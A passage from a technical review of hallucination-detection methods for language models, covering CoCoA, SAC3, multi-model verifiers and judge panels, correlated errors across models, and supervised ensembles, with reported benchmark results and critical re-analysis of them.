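| He plays baseball | 2.30 | 0.6 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Football | 1.61 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| Soccer | 3.00 | 0.6 | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| Basketball | 3.00 | 0.8 | 2.40 | 1.43 |

CoCoA separates "Baseball" from "Basketball", but it still gives "Soccer" almost twice the score of "Football". It avoids adding up unstable probabilities, but the one probability it still uses is no more stable than before.

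One test supports focusing on the answer shown. Vashurin and colleagues replaced that answer's mean dissimilarity with the average dissimilarity over all pairs of samples. With Llama and perplexity, the ratio fell on six of seven datasets, by 0.002 to 0.034, and rose by 0.002 on the other.

### When one factor is near zero

If every sample means the same as the answer, the dissimilarity is 0, so the product is also 0, however improbable the wording. This removes the false alarms that token uncertainty raises over unusual wording, but it also hides wrong answers that the model repeats in different words.

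A low token score has a similar effect. In the earlier ten-word sentence, where only the word naming the sport was uncertain, the average uncertainty per word is 0.12. If half the samples name another sport, CoCoA gives 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06, about a tenth of the score for "Baseball", although a similar share of samples disagrees in both cases. If the token score is instead −log p for the whole sentence, CoCoA gives 0.58, so the choice of token score matters a lot for long answers.

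CoCoA therefore behaves like a soft version of the "both" rule. In Chauhan's DECK grid, it should give its highest scores to Confabulations, where both signals are high, and lower scores to Drift and Knotted errors, where only one is high.

Multiplying the two signals is easier than averaging them because an operator doesn't need to put them on a common scale first. For example, doubling every token score doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged.

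### Tests on three base models

Vashurin and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B, which have not been trained to act as assistants. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, CoQA, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects). They also translated French and German into English and summarized texts from one dataset.

The prediction-rejection ratio is computed over rejection rates of up to 50%. It measures how well a score predicts answer quality, which isn't always the same as detecting hallucinations. For translation, quality is the rating from an automatic metric that also rewards fluency. The next table gives the ratios for greedy decoding, with CoCoA using perplexity as its token score.

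| Model and task | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Dissimilarity alone | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, questions | 0.409 | 0.381 | 0.437 | 0.454 |
| Llama, translation | 0.399 | 0.386 | 0.421 | 0.481 |
| Llama, summaries | 0.328 | 0.369 | 0.024 | 0.387 |
| Mistral, questions | 0.475 | 0.424 | 0.471 | 0.494 |
| Mistral, translation | 0.383 | 0.427 | 0.392 | 0.472 |
| Mistral, summaries | 0.287 | 0.204 | 0.051 | 0.286 |
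| Falcon, questions | 0.475 | 0.456 | 0.494 | 0.523 |
| Falcon, translation | 0.356 | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.508 |
| Falcon, summaries | 0.201 | 0.155 | 0.226 | 0.229 |

CoCoA beat both of its components in all nine cases. Its average gain was 0.065 over perplexity but only 0.037 over the better component. On Mistral's summaries, it gained 0.082 over perplexity, but plain sequence probability did just as well without extra samples.

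An earlier version of the paper led with results from a different set-up, in which the model writes several answers and the system keeps the most probable one. The latest version moves those results to an appendix. In that set-up, with Llama, CoCoA raised perplexity's ratio from 0.532 to 0.571 on questions and from 0.563 to 0.617 on translation, but lowered it from 0.458 to 0.450 on summaries.

Scores on the question sets are higher with the most probable sample than with greedy decoding, mainly because of arithmetic. Llama's arithmetic accuracy fell from 54.8% with greedy decoding to 26.1% with the most probable sample, while perplexity's ratio rose from 0.303 to 0.911. When GPT-4o graded the most probable samples instead, the ratio was only 0.185, so the high figure seems to depend on how the original grader treated those answers. On the other three question sets, the two set-ups give similar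 results. CoCoA raises the average from 0.406 to 0.453 with the most probable sample and from 0.407 to 0.461 with greedy decoding.

On MMLU, however, plain sequence probability beat the version of CoCoA built on it for all three models under greedy decoding, for example by 0.508 to 0.485 with Llama. This would be expected if the answer is a single letter, because the two signals then measure almost the same thing.

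Vashurin and colleagues also report AUROC for the question sets, with GPT-4o as the grader. For Llama's greedy answers, applying CoCoA to perplexity raised AUROC from 0.815 to 0.848 on trivia, from 0.640 to 0.699 on CoQA and from 0.661 to 0.745 on arithmetic, but lowered it from 0.778 to 0.770 on MMLU. The paper says CoCoA methods are the best across all tasks and models, but this refers to averages over datasets. Another method, semantic density, scored 0.855 on trivia but only 0.540 on CoQA.

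The best similarity measure depends on the task. Replacing the default with AlignScore raised the ratio from 0.380 to 0.422 for Llama's summaries but lowered it from 0.444 to 0.346 for French translations. The summary result may be inflated, since AlignScore also graded the summaries.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Vashurin and colleagues also tried adding the two factors, and they conclude that multiplication works better on average. The margin depends on the token score. With perplexity and greedy decoding, the sum scored higher than the product on 7 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, the same on 3 and lower on 11. Its largest advantage was on arithmetic with Mistral, where it scored 0.494 and the product scored 0.467.

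With sequence probability, the sum won on only 3 of 21, all on MMLU. The cause is probably the scale problem described earlier, because the dissimilarity can't exceed 1 while −log p for a long answer can be many times larger. On German translation with Llama, the sum scored 0.462, almost the same as sequence probability alone (0.456), while the product scored 0.582. The paper doesn't test a sum of rescaled scores, which would be a fairer comparison.

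The sum did best in some tests where the system returned the answer that agreed most with the other samples. On French translation with token entropy, the sum beat the product for all three models, by 0.034 to 0.049, and the product did worse than entropy alone. This is probably because choosing answers for their agreement leaves the dissimilarities small, and the product then magnifies minor differences between them.

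The results of adding token entropy to dissimilarity under greedy decoding look like an error. On Llama's summaries, the sum scored −0.331, although entropy alone scored 0.357 and dissimilarity alone scored 0.024. When two scores each rank answers better than chance, their sum should rarely rank them this badly. One possible cause is a reversed sign, since the same sum scored 0.457 when the system kept the most probable sample.

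### An independent comparison

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested CoCoA on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 trained as an assistant. It used 500 questions each from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), TriviaQA and GSM8K, and 310 from SQuAD 2.0 after removing the unanswerable ones. CoCoA used sequence probability and ten samples, while the other sampling methods used five.

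One of those methods is related to BSDetector. The model states its confidence in each of five answers, and the score is the majority answer's share of the total confidence. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | BoolQ | SQuAD | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.646 | 0.573 | 0.700 | 0.548 |
| Stated confidence with agreement | 0.636 | 0.746 | 0.690 | 0.736 |
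| Consistency | – | 0.758 | 0.793 | – |
| Sequence probability | 0.673 | 0.836 | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| CoCoA | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.786 |

According to the paper's abstract, CoCoA is the most reliable method overall and better separates right from wrong answers. The AUROCs don't support the second claim, since CoCoA averages 0.790 and sequence probability averages 0.797. CoCoA's AUROC is higher in two comparisons, but the differences are too small to mean much, particularly on SQuAD, where the model made only about 34 errors. On arithmetic, CoCoA's AUROC is 0.052 lower, which is harder to attribute to chance.

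Vashurin and colleagues found the opposite on arithmetic, where adding dissimilarity to sequence probability raised AUROC from 0.669 to 0.718 with Llama 3.1 8B. The studies differ in model, prompt and similarity measure, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement. Hobelsberger and colleagues measured similarity with an entailment classifier, which may not detect that two worked solutions differ in one number.

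Adding agreement to stated confidence helped a lot on SQuAD and GSM8K, where the model's confidence in a single answer averaged 97.6% and 98.8%. But on the two datasets where consistency was also tested alone, it did better than the combination. BSDetector could have the same problem if a model nearly always rates its answers as correct, because S would then be almost constant and the ranking would depend almost entirely on O.

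CoCoA's calibration error was lower than sequence probability's on three sets: 0.160 against 0.203 on BoolQ, 0.062 against 0.122 on SQuAD, and 0.081 against 0.104 on GSM8K. On TriviaQA it was higher, at 0.167 against 0.147. These differences may partly be a side effect of rescaling. Hobelsberger and colleagues turned each score into a confidence by min–max rescaling, without labels. CoCoA's average confidence was higher than sequence probability's on every set, which brought it closer to the model's accuracy on the first three sets and further from it on TriviaQA. An operator who needs calibrated probabilities would do better to fit them to labelled answers.

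Hobelsberger and colleagues also tested keeping only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8. On TriviaQA, this kept 264 of 500 answers and raised accuracy from 60.8% to 87.1%. They don't report the same test for sequence probability, but its AUROC equals CoCoA's, which suggests it could have done about as well.

For high-risk uses, they suggest the maximum rule instead of the product, but they report no results for it.

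### Whether the extra samples are worth the cost

Sequence probability takes almost no extra computation, whereas CoCoA with ten samples requires the model to write ten more answers and a second model to compare them. In the independent comparison, CoCoA brought no improvement on trivia and gave a worse ranking on arithmetic. The gains were larger in the tests by Vashurin and colleagues, especially on translation. An operator should therefore measure the gain over the best token score on the intended task before deciding to use samples.

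Because the mean dissimilarity can't exceed 1, the product can't exceed the token score. If an answer's token score is already below the alarm threshold, the answer will pass regardless of the samples, so the system can skip sampling without changing the verdict. With a threshold of 1, for example, "Baseball" passes on its token score of 0.92. Sampling can clear answers that the token score alone would have flagged at that threshold, but it can't flag any new ones.

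CoCoA Light reduces computation by replacing the samples with a small network that estimates the dissimilarity from the model's activations. Under greedy decoding, it improved on perplexity by an average of 0.062, compared with 0.065 for full CoCoA, and it outperformed the full version on translation for all three models. Like a probe, it requires access to activations and may become less accurate on unfamiliar data.

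Asking for several answers in a single call can also reduce the cost. Hobelsberger and colleagues found that five answers from one call gave a consistency AUROC of 0.793 on TriviaQA, the same as five separate calls. On SQuAD, the single call gave 0.739 and separate calls gave 0.758. They did not try this with CoCoA. For models such as LLaDA that write by repeated refinement, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts CoCoA to measure dissimilarity along the refinement path, and tests independent samples only as an addition.

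## Adding other language models as checkers

A second language model may not share an error that the first repeats with confidence. If the first model always answers that Masahito Noto plays baseball and the second answers football, at least one is wrong. A system can ask several models the same question and compare their answers, or ask one or more LLM judges to check a finished answer. Chauhan recommends a judge from another provider for confident, repeated errors, though the judge's results only partly fitted Chauhan's grid. Both approaches are less effective when different models often make the same mistake.

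### SAC3: rephrased questions and a second model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, check an answer in five steps:

1. A language model writes ten rephrasings of the question, and the system discards any whose meaning has changed.
2. The target model, which wrote the answer, answers each rephrasing once.
3. A second model, the verifier, answers the original question and the rephrasings.
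4. A language model compares each new question and answer, taken as a pair, with the original pair. It scores 0 if they mean the same and 1 if they don't.
5. SAC3 averages the scores from each source and adds the averages, with an adjustable weight on the verifier's share.

Step 4 compares pairs because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another.

GPT-3.5 repeatedly and wrongly answered that 3691 is not prime. When asked whether 3691 can "only be divided by 1 and 3691", it answered correctly. Rewording a question can therefore expose a repeated error without a second model.

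The researchers used two sets of 250 questions to test how much each part contributes. The table gives AUROC for answers from GPT-3.5, with the open model Guanaco 33B as verifier.

| Check | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of GPT-3.5 on the same question | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| GPT-3.5 on rephrased questions | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Guanaco's answers | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Rephrasing and Guanaco together | 0.870 | 0.772 |

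In SAC3, adding a verifier model to question rephrasing helped on HotpotQA but not on Natural Questions. SAC3's best-known scores, 0.994 on questions about prime numbers and 0.997 on questions about US senators, come from rephrasing alone.

A verifier that lacks the relevant knowledge can also make detection worse. In a test on 500 false answers about senators, rephrasing alone caught 97.0%. Guanaco caught only 45.6%, because it often declined to answer, and combining the two caught 85.6%.

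### Pooling answers from a team of models

*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) extends semantic entropy to several models. The system divides 40 samples equally among the models, groups the answers by meaning, and returns the answer with the most samples. Its suspicion score is the entropy of the groups, which it computes from each group's share of the samples instead of from token probabilities.

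If one model wrongly outputs "baseball" in all 40 samples, the entropy of the answers is 0. If the 40 samples are instead split evenly between that model and a second one that always outputs "football", the entropy is 0.69. If the second model also outputs "baseball" every time, the entropy stays at 0 and the error goes undetected.

The researchers formed teams from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters and tested them on 11 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. They compared each team with its members, giving each member all 40 samples. Of 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, 92% had a higher AUROC than their best member. The average gain was 1.8%, which would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.815. The gain over the median member was 5.6%, which is more relevant to an operator who doesn't know which model is best for the task.

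Teams of models with mismatched abilities did worse. Of the teams chosen only for their average strength, 81% beat their best member on AUROC, compared with 68% of those chosen only for similar ability. Till and colleagues found that weaker models disagree with correct answers more often, which causes false alarms.

The 586 teams share the same 15 models, so they are far from 586 independent tests. A team's answer can also differ from any one member's, so its AUROC measures detection on a partly different set of errors. That measure suits a system that can choose its answer, but it doesn't directly measure how well a team would check answers that one fixed model has already given.

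### Calling the verifier only when the first model wavers

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) kept the target model's answers fixed. They estimated how well any method could detect hallucinations from agreement among the target's samples by training a neural network on labelled examples of that agreement. The best existing consistency scores did almost as well as the network, so a better formula for the same samples would gain little. Adding samples from a verifier model raised the estimated limit, even when the verifier was weaker than the target.

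Their two-stage method works as follows:

1. Draw ten answers from the target model and compute their average disagreement.
2. Accept the answer if the disagreement is below a lower threshold, and flag it if it is above an upper one.
3. Otherwise, draw ten answers from the verifier and compute the average disagreement between the two models' answers. Flag the answer if this exceeds a third threshold.

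The thresholds come from labelled questions, and the operator chooses what share of questions may reach the verifier. Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairs of target and verifier on three question sets. The table shows results with Llama 3 70B as the verifier, averaged over the other models as targets.

| Questions | Largest AUROC gain over consistency alone | Verifier calls for 70% of the gain | Verifier calls for 95% of the gain |
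|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 72.0% |

The gains are substantial, but Xue and colleagues overstate the savings when they describe the compute required as very low. Keeping 95% of the gain saves only 13.5% to 28% of the verifier calls. By their formula, even with 28% of the calls saved, a 70-billion-parameter verifier for a 7-billion-parameter target would still add about seven times the compute of the consistency check.

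Like other staged systems that check consistency first, this one accepts errors that the model repeats across samples, which are the ones a second model is most useful for catching. If all ten samples are "baseball" and the verifier would answer "football" seven times in ten, the disagreement between the models would be 0.7, but the verifier never runs. This may be why the system had to call the verifier on most questions to keep 95% of the gain, although the study doesn't separate repeated errors from varying ones. A weighted average of the two disagreement scores avoids the problem, but it requires running the verifier on every question.

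### How often models make the same mistake

Multiple-choice tests allow a direct count of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the public leaderboard HELM and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with the 33% and 13% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models trained separately would exceed these baselines. Whatever the cause, a checker that makes the same mistake as the model it checks will miss it.

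More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. In the HELM regression, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the share of their joint errors on which they matched was about 13.5 percentage points higher than for an average pair. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer 6.6 and a shared architecture 7.6.

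These results seem to conflict with those of Till and colleagues, whose stronger teams gained more. They suggest that stronger models share more errors, which weakens a team, but that each also repeats its own errors more, which weakens the single-model score used for comparison.

Recent studies also find many shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. In an exploratory comparison on graduate-level science questions, Ding found that GPT and Claude models in the two smaller of three tiers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance.

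### Why a different model family may not help much

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

both accept = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each accepts 20% of false claims. With r = 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping r at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In this example, a modest improvement in accuracy helps more than a sizeable drop in correlation.

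Mixing model families had an even smaller measured effect. Gorbett and colleagues fitted probes to 15 open models and tested them on five datasets. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. On average, the less accurate probe in a pair rejected only about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate one accepted.

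The researchers also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They ask both models about two claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted when asked directly were false, but these contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false. The method can't detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those verdicts are consistent.

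Pairwise correlations are also a poor guide to how often a whole panel fails. If three models are each wrong on half the questions and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could still be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 25% of questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3%.

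No vote can give the right answer when every model is wrong, so these failures limit how accurate a team can be. They limit detection less, because a detector can still flag a question when the models' wrong answers differ. The models' shared blind spot is the set of questions on which they all give the same wrong answer.

### Nine judges worth about two

Panels of judges face the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to what a verifier does when it compares a claim with evidence. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

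effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and r = 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

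On MNLI, Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The published counts imply that they gave the same wrong label on 29 of these, which is 9% of their unanimous verdicts. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or with a standard statistical model of annotators, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the estimate for independent judges.

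Two features of the test make panels look worse than they might elsewhere. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, and two-thirds of the items were chosen from those with medium or high disagreement, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable interpretations. The best judge was also identified from the test results, which an operator wouldn't have in advance. Kohli notes that an earlier study by Verga and colleagues, which favoured panels, compared them with the average judge. That is an easier standard to meet, since a panel can outperform its average member without outperforming its best.

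### Judges on real conversations

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, tested panels on hallucinations from ordinary use. They took 400 conversations from a public collection recorded in 2023, each with two questions and two responses. Human annotators marked 251 of the 800 responses (31.4%) as hallucinated. Six models judged each response without documents or examples, and the researchers combined their verdicts by majority vote in three ways.

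| Judge or panel | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.633 | 0.645 | 0.639 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.539 | 0.721 | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.539 | 0.498 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.544 | 0.490 | 0.516 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.569 | 0.458 | 0.508 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.620 | 0.279 | 0.385 |
| Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 | 0.600 | 0.657 | 0.627 |
| Gemma, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 | 0.588 | 0.638 | 0.612 |
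| All except Mistral | 0.602 | 0.578 | 0.589 |

The panels' F1 scores varied much less than those of the single judges, partly because the panels overlap and leave out Mistral, the weakest judge. No panel beat the best single-judge score on any of the three measures. The first panel had slightly higher recall than Qwen3 but lower recall than Gemma.

Ren and colleagues attribute this result to correlated errors but don't measure them. Their published scores allow a rough check on the first panel. If its three judges' errors had been independent, both on hallucinations and on correct responses, a majority vote would have caught 68% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 63 of the 549 correct responses. Its F1 would have been about 0.70, well above Qwen3's. The actual panel caught 66% but wrongly flagged 110 correct responses. The judges' errors were therefore correlated, and the main harm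 came from judges wrongly flagging the same correct responses.

Some of those false alarms may be labelling mistakes, which make accurate judges appear to make the same errors. The annotators agreed only moderately, with an average F1 of 0.738 when one annotator's labels were scored against another's. A single person labelled half of the conversations.

### Combining models to label training data

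A group of models can also label the examples used to train a detector. The group then runs only during training, and each new answer is checked by one small detector, whereas a panel of judges has to run all its members every time.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, had four critic models mark the wrong passages in solutions to math problems. The researchers converted these marks into a score for each token and merged the scores using either a plain average or learned weights. They chose the weights that made the merged scores best match labels from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, on a small validation set. The table gives the F1 of the merged labels on solutions that contained errors.

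| Critics | Plain average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 0.700 | 0.788 |
| The same two and QwQ 32B | 0.668 | 0.788 |
| All four | 0.602 | 0.782 |

Each additional critic made the plain average worse, perhaps partly because of the cut-off. A token counted as wrong only if its average score exceeded 0.5, so a token that two of the four critics always marked would not count. Learned weights prevented this decline, but the third and fourth critics still gave no improvement over the first two.

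Merging did help when Min and colleagues trained detectors on the labels. A detector trained on the weighted labels did better than one trained on the plain average or one trained only on labels from o4-mini, the strongest critic. However, GPT-5 and o3 also supplied the reference labels for the evaluation, so a mistake that these two models share would count as correct both in fitting the weights and in testing the detector. Unlike a live panel, a trained detector also can't benefit from a new judge until someone relabels the data and retrains it.

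### When a second model adds information

A second model adds information if it often disagrees with the first when the first is confidently wrong, and rarely when the first is right. The evidence favours a second model that is at least as accurate as the first on the questions being checked. Having a different developer is a weaker guide to whether a model will help, because accurate models from different companies share many errors. If both models have learned the same misconception, the second will usually repeat the error, and their agreement will make it look better supported.

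An operator can measure this on labelled answers that the first model gave in every sample. Suppose the second model repeats 60% of the wrong answers and disagrees with 10% of the correct ones. Among 1,000 such answers, 50 of which are wrong, comparing the two models would flag 20 errors and 95 correct answers, so 17% of the flags would be right. The flags could still help the operator decide which answers to check against outside evidence, but the other 30 errors would go unflagged because both models gave the same wrong answer.

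## Trained ensembles and how well they hold up on new data

An operator who labels answers to test a second model can also use them to train a supervised ensemble, a classifier that combines the scores of several detectors into one estimate of whether an answer is correct. The classifier learns how much weight to give each detector's score. HALT-RAG, which combines two entailment classifiers with word statistics, is one such ensemble. The risk is that the learned weights suit the training data but not new answers.

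Researchers often call an ensemble "robust", but the word covers several properties that need separate tests.

| Property | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Works on a new dataset of the same kind | Train on one set of math problems and test on another |
| Works on a new subject | Train on math problems and test on factual questions |
| Works for a new generating model | Train on GPT-4o's answers and test on Gemini's |
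| Needs few labels | Train on 100 labelled answers instead of 700 |
| Copes with missing signals | Train without token probabilities |

Beating the best member on every dataset after retraining the ensemble on each one shows that the training method is widely useful, but not that an ensemble trained on one dataset will hold up on another without retraining.

### How training turns several scores into one

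Training has four steps:

1. Collect the model's answers to typical questions.
2. Grade each answer as correct or hallucinated.
3. Compute every detector's score for each answer.
4. Fit a rule that predicts the grades from the scores, and test it on graded answers left out of the fitting.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use a weighted average as the rule. They convert each score to a confidence between 0 and 1, where high means "probably correct", and compute

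confidence = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + w_K·s_K,

where the K weights are never negative and add up to 1. An optimisation program tries many sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the graded answers. It then picks the threshold with the highest F1. It can also choose the weights and the threshold together.

This average can't subtract a score, as the 2 : −1 rule did earlier, because its weights can't be negative. Logistic regression can:

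P(correct) = σ(b + w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + w_K·s_K).

Here the weights and the offset b can take any value. Suppose training on a consistency score and a token probability gives weights of 4 and 2 and an offset of −3. An answer with a consistency of 0.6 and a token probability of 0.5 gets a score of σ(4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 − 3) = σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60.

A random forest averages the outputs of several hundred decision trees, each built from a random sample of the training answers. A tree can apply different rules to different cases, for example by using token probability only when the model's sampled answers disagree. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors that remain.

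Training can't help an ensemble detect errors that all its scores miss. If every sample names baseball as Masahito Noto's sport, with a token probability of 0.98, the logistic regression above gives that wrong answer a confidence of 0.95. If 10% of answers with such scores are wrong, the best any trained rule can do is assign every answer with those scores a 10% risk.

### The studies from 2025

Bouchard and Chauhan tested their weighted average on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, with 1,000 questions from each of six sets and 15 extra samples per question. The candidates were consistency scores, LLM judges and, for Gemini only, two token-probability scores. With Gemini, the ensemble had a higher F1 than the best single score on one set, school arithmetic (0.62 to 0.58). It tied on two sets and trailed by 0.01 to 0.04 on the other three. F1 here measures how well a method identifies correct answers,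 not hallucinations.

The paper concludes that ensembles typically outperform their individual components. This is a fair conclusion when the ensemble is compared with an ordinary component, but not with the best one.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) combined 19 methods using only 100 labelled answers and tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on trivia and school arithmetic. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio.

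| Rule | Trivia, Llama | Trivia, GPT | Arithmetic, Llama | Arithmetic, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average of normalised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Averaging normalised scores gave the largest gain, 0.06 on trivia with GPT-4o-mini, but scored 0.10 below the best single method on arithmetic with Llama. The linear model was steadier, winning in three cases and tying in the fourth. A single decision tree did badly in every case, probably because it fitted chance patterns in the 100 examples.

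The figure of 100 labels excludes those used to train two of the 19 methods, SAPLMA and a token-probability classifier called LARS. Bakman and colleagues had trained these two on 13,000 and 18,000 labelled questions, some of them from the same two datasets. Without these two methods, the linear model gained 0.05 on trivia with Llama and 0.02 in two other cases, and lost 0.01 on arithmetic with GPT-4o-mini.

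### A larger test on four models

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, studied the question on a larger scale. ("UQ" stands for uncertainty quantification.) They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on nine datasets:

- two sets of math problems, BigMath and OpenR1-Math;
- two sets of factual questions, HotpotQA and SimpleQA;
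- DROP, a reading-comprehension set;
- two sets of programming problems, merged for the main comparison;
- two sets of paragraphs that the models wrote about rivers and edible mushrooms, with each claim scored separately.

The ensembles could use 19 scores for short answers, 15 for code and 8 for claims. All the scores came from token probabilities, ten extra samples, or the model's rating of its own answer. None used retrieved documents or a different model's answers.

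A language model graded the short answers against reference answers. On a sample of 400, its grades agreed with one human annotator's on 98.8% of answers and with another's on 96.2%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 97.5%. The researchers checked code by running test cases and checked claims against Wikipedia.

Each dataset was split at random 25 times, with 70% used for training and 30% for testing. The ensembles compared were a weighted average, logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting. With the programming datasets merged, there were eight tests per model, or 32 settings in total. The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of the 32 settings.

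| Data | Best single score, mean of four models | Best ensemble, mean of four models | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 0.84 | 0.87 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| OpenR1-Math | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| DROP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| HotpotQA | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| SimpleQA | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Code | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Mushrooms | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
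| Rivers | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.02 to 0.04 |

The gains are frequent but mostly small. On the five sets of short answers, they average 0.03, and only 5 of the 20 exceed 0.05.

Chauhan and colleagues picked both the best single score and the best of the four ensemble types after seeing the test results, so both sides of the comparison benefit from hindsight. They point out that no operator could pick the single score this way. Logistic regression would still have done well if an operator had chosen it in advance. At the two decimal places published, it beat the best single score in 25 settings, tied in five and lost in two.

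Some results are less certain than their published intervals suggest. Gemini 2.5 Flash made only about 70 errors on the 1,000 HotpotQA questions. With so few errors, a standard formula gives an interval of about ±0.06 for an AUROC of 0.82. The paper gives ±0.02, apparently calculated as if 25 overlapping splits were independent. The difference between two scores tested on the same answers can be estimated more precisely than this, but a gain of 0.004 on that set is still too small to show a real improvement. Agreement across settings is better evidence than the result from any one setting.

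In Chauhan and colleagues' results, CoCoA, which multiplies token probability by similarity to the samples, ranked first among single scores on DROP with Gemini 2.5 Flash and on BigMath and HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best ensemble beat it by 0.03 to 0.06 in those three settings, so the paper's claim that CoCoA was never the top scorer is true only if the ranking includes the ensembles.

### How many labels an ensemble needs

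The weighted average usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 labelled answers, and logistic regression after 200 to 300. Random forests needed more labelled answers but sometimes ended with higher scores. On OpenR1-Math with the two Gemini models, the forest reached 0.90, while the weighted average levelled off between 0.80 and 0.86. Gradient boosting sometimes got worse with more data. On GPT-4o-mini's claims about rivers, its AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.663. Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the best compromise.

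The earlier study by Bouchard and Chauhan found the opposite. Logistic regression did worse than most of the individual scores it combined, and the researchers left it out of their results. Neither paper explains the difference. The 2026 study used cross-validation to choose how strongly to regularize the weights, which matters when there are many overlapping scores and few labels.

The number of hallucinations among the labelled answers probably matters more than the total number of answers. A random sample of 100 HotpotQA answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash would contain about 7 hallucinations, which is very few for setting 19 weights. A sample of 100 of its SimpleQA answers would contain about 69. An operator whose model is right 93% of the time would have to grade about 700 answers to find 50 hallucinations.

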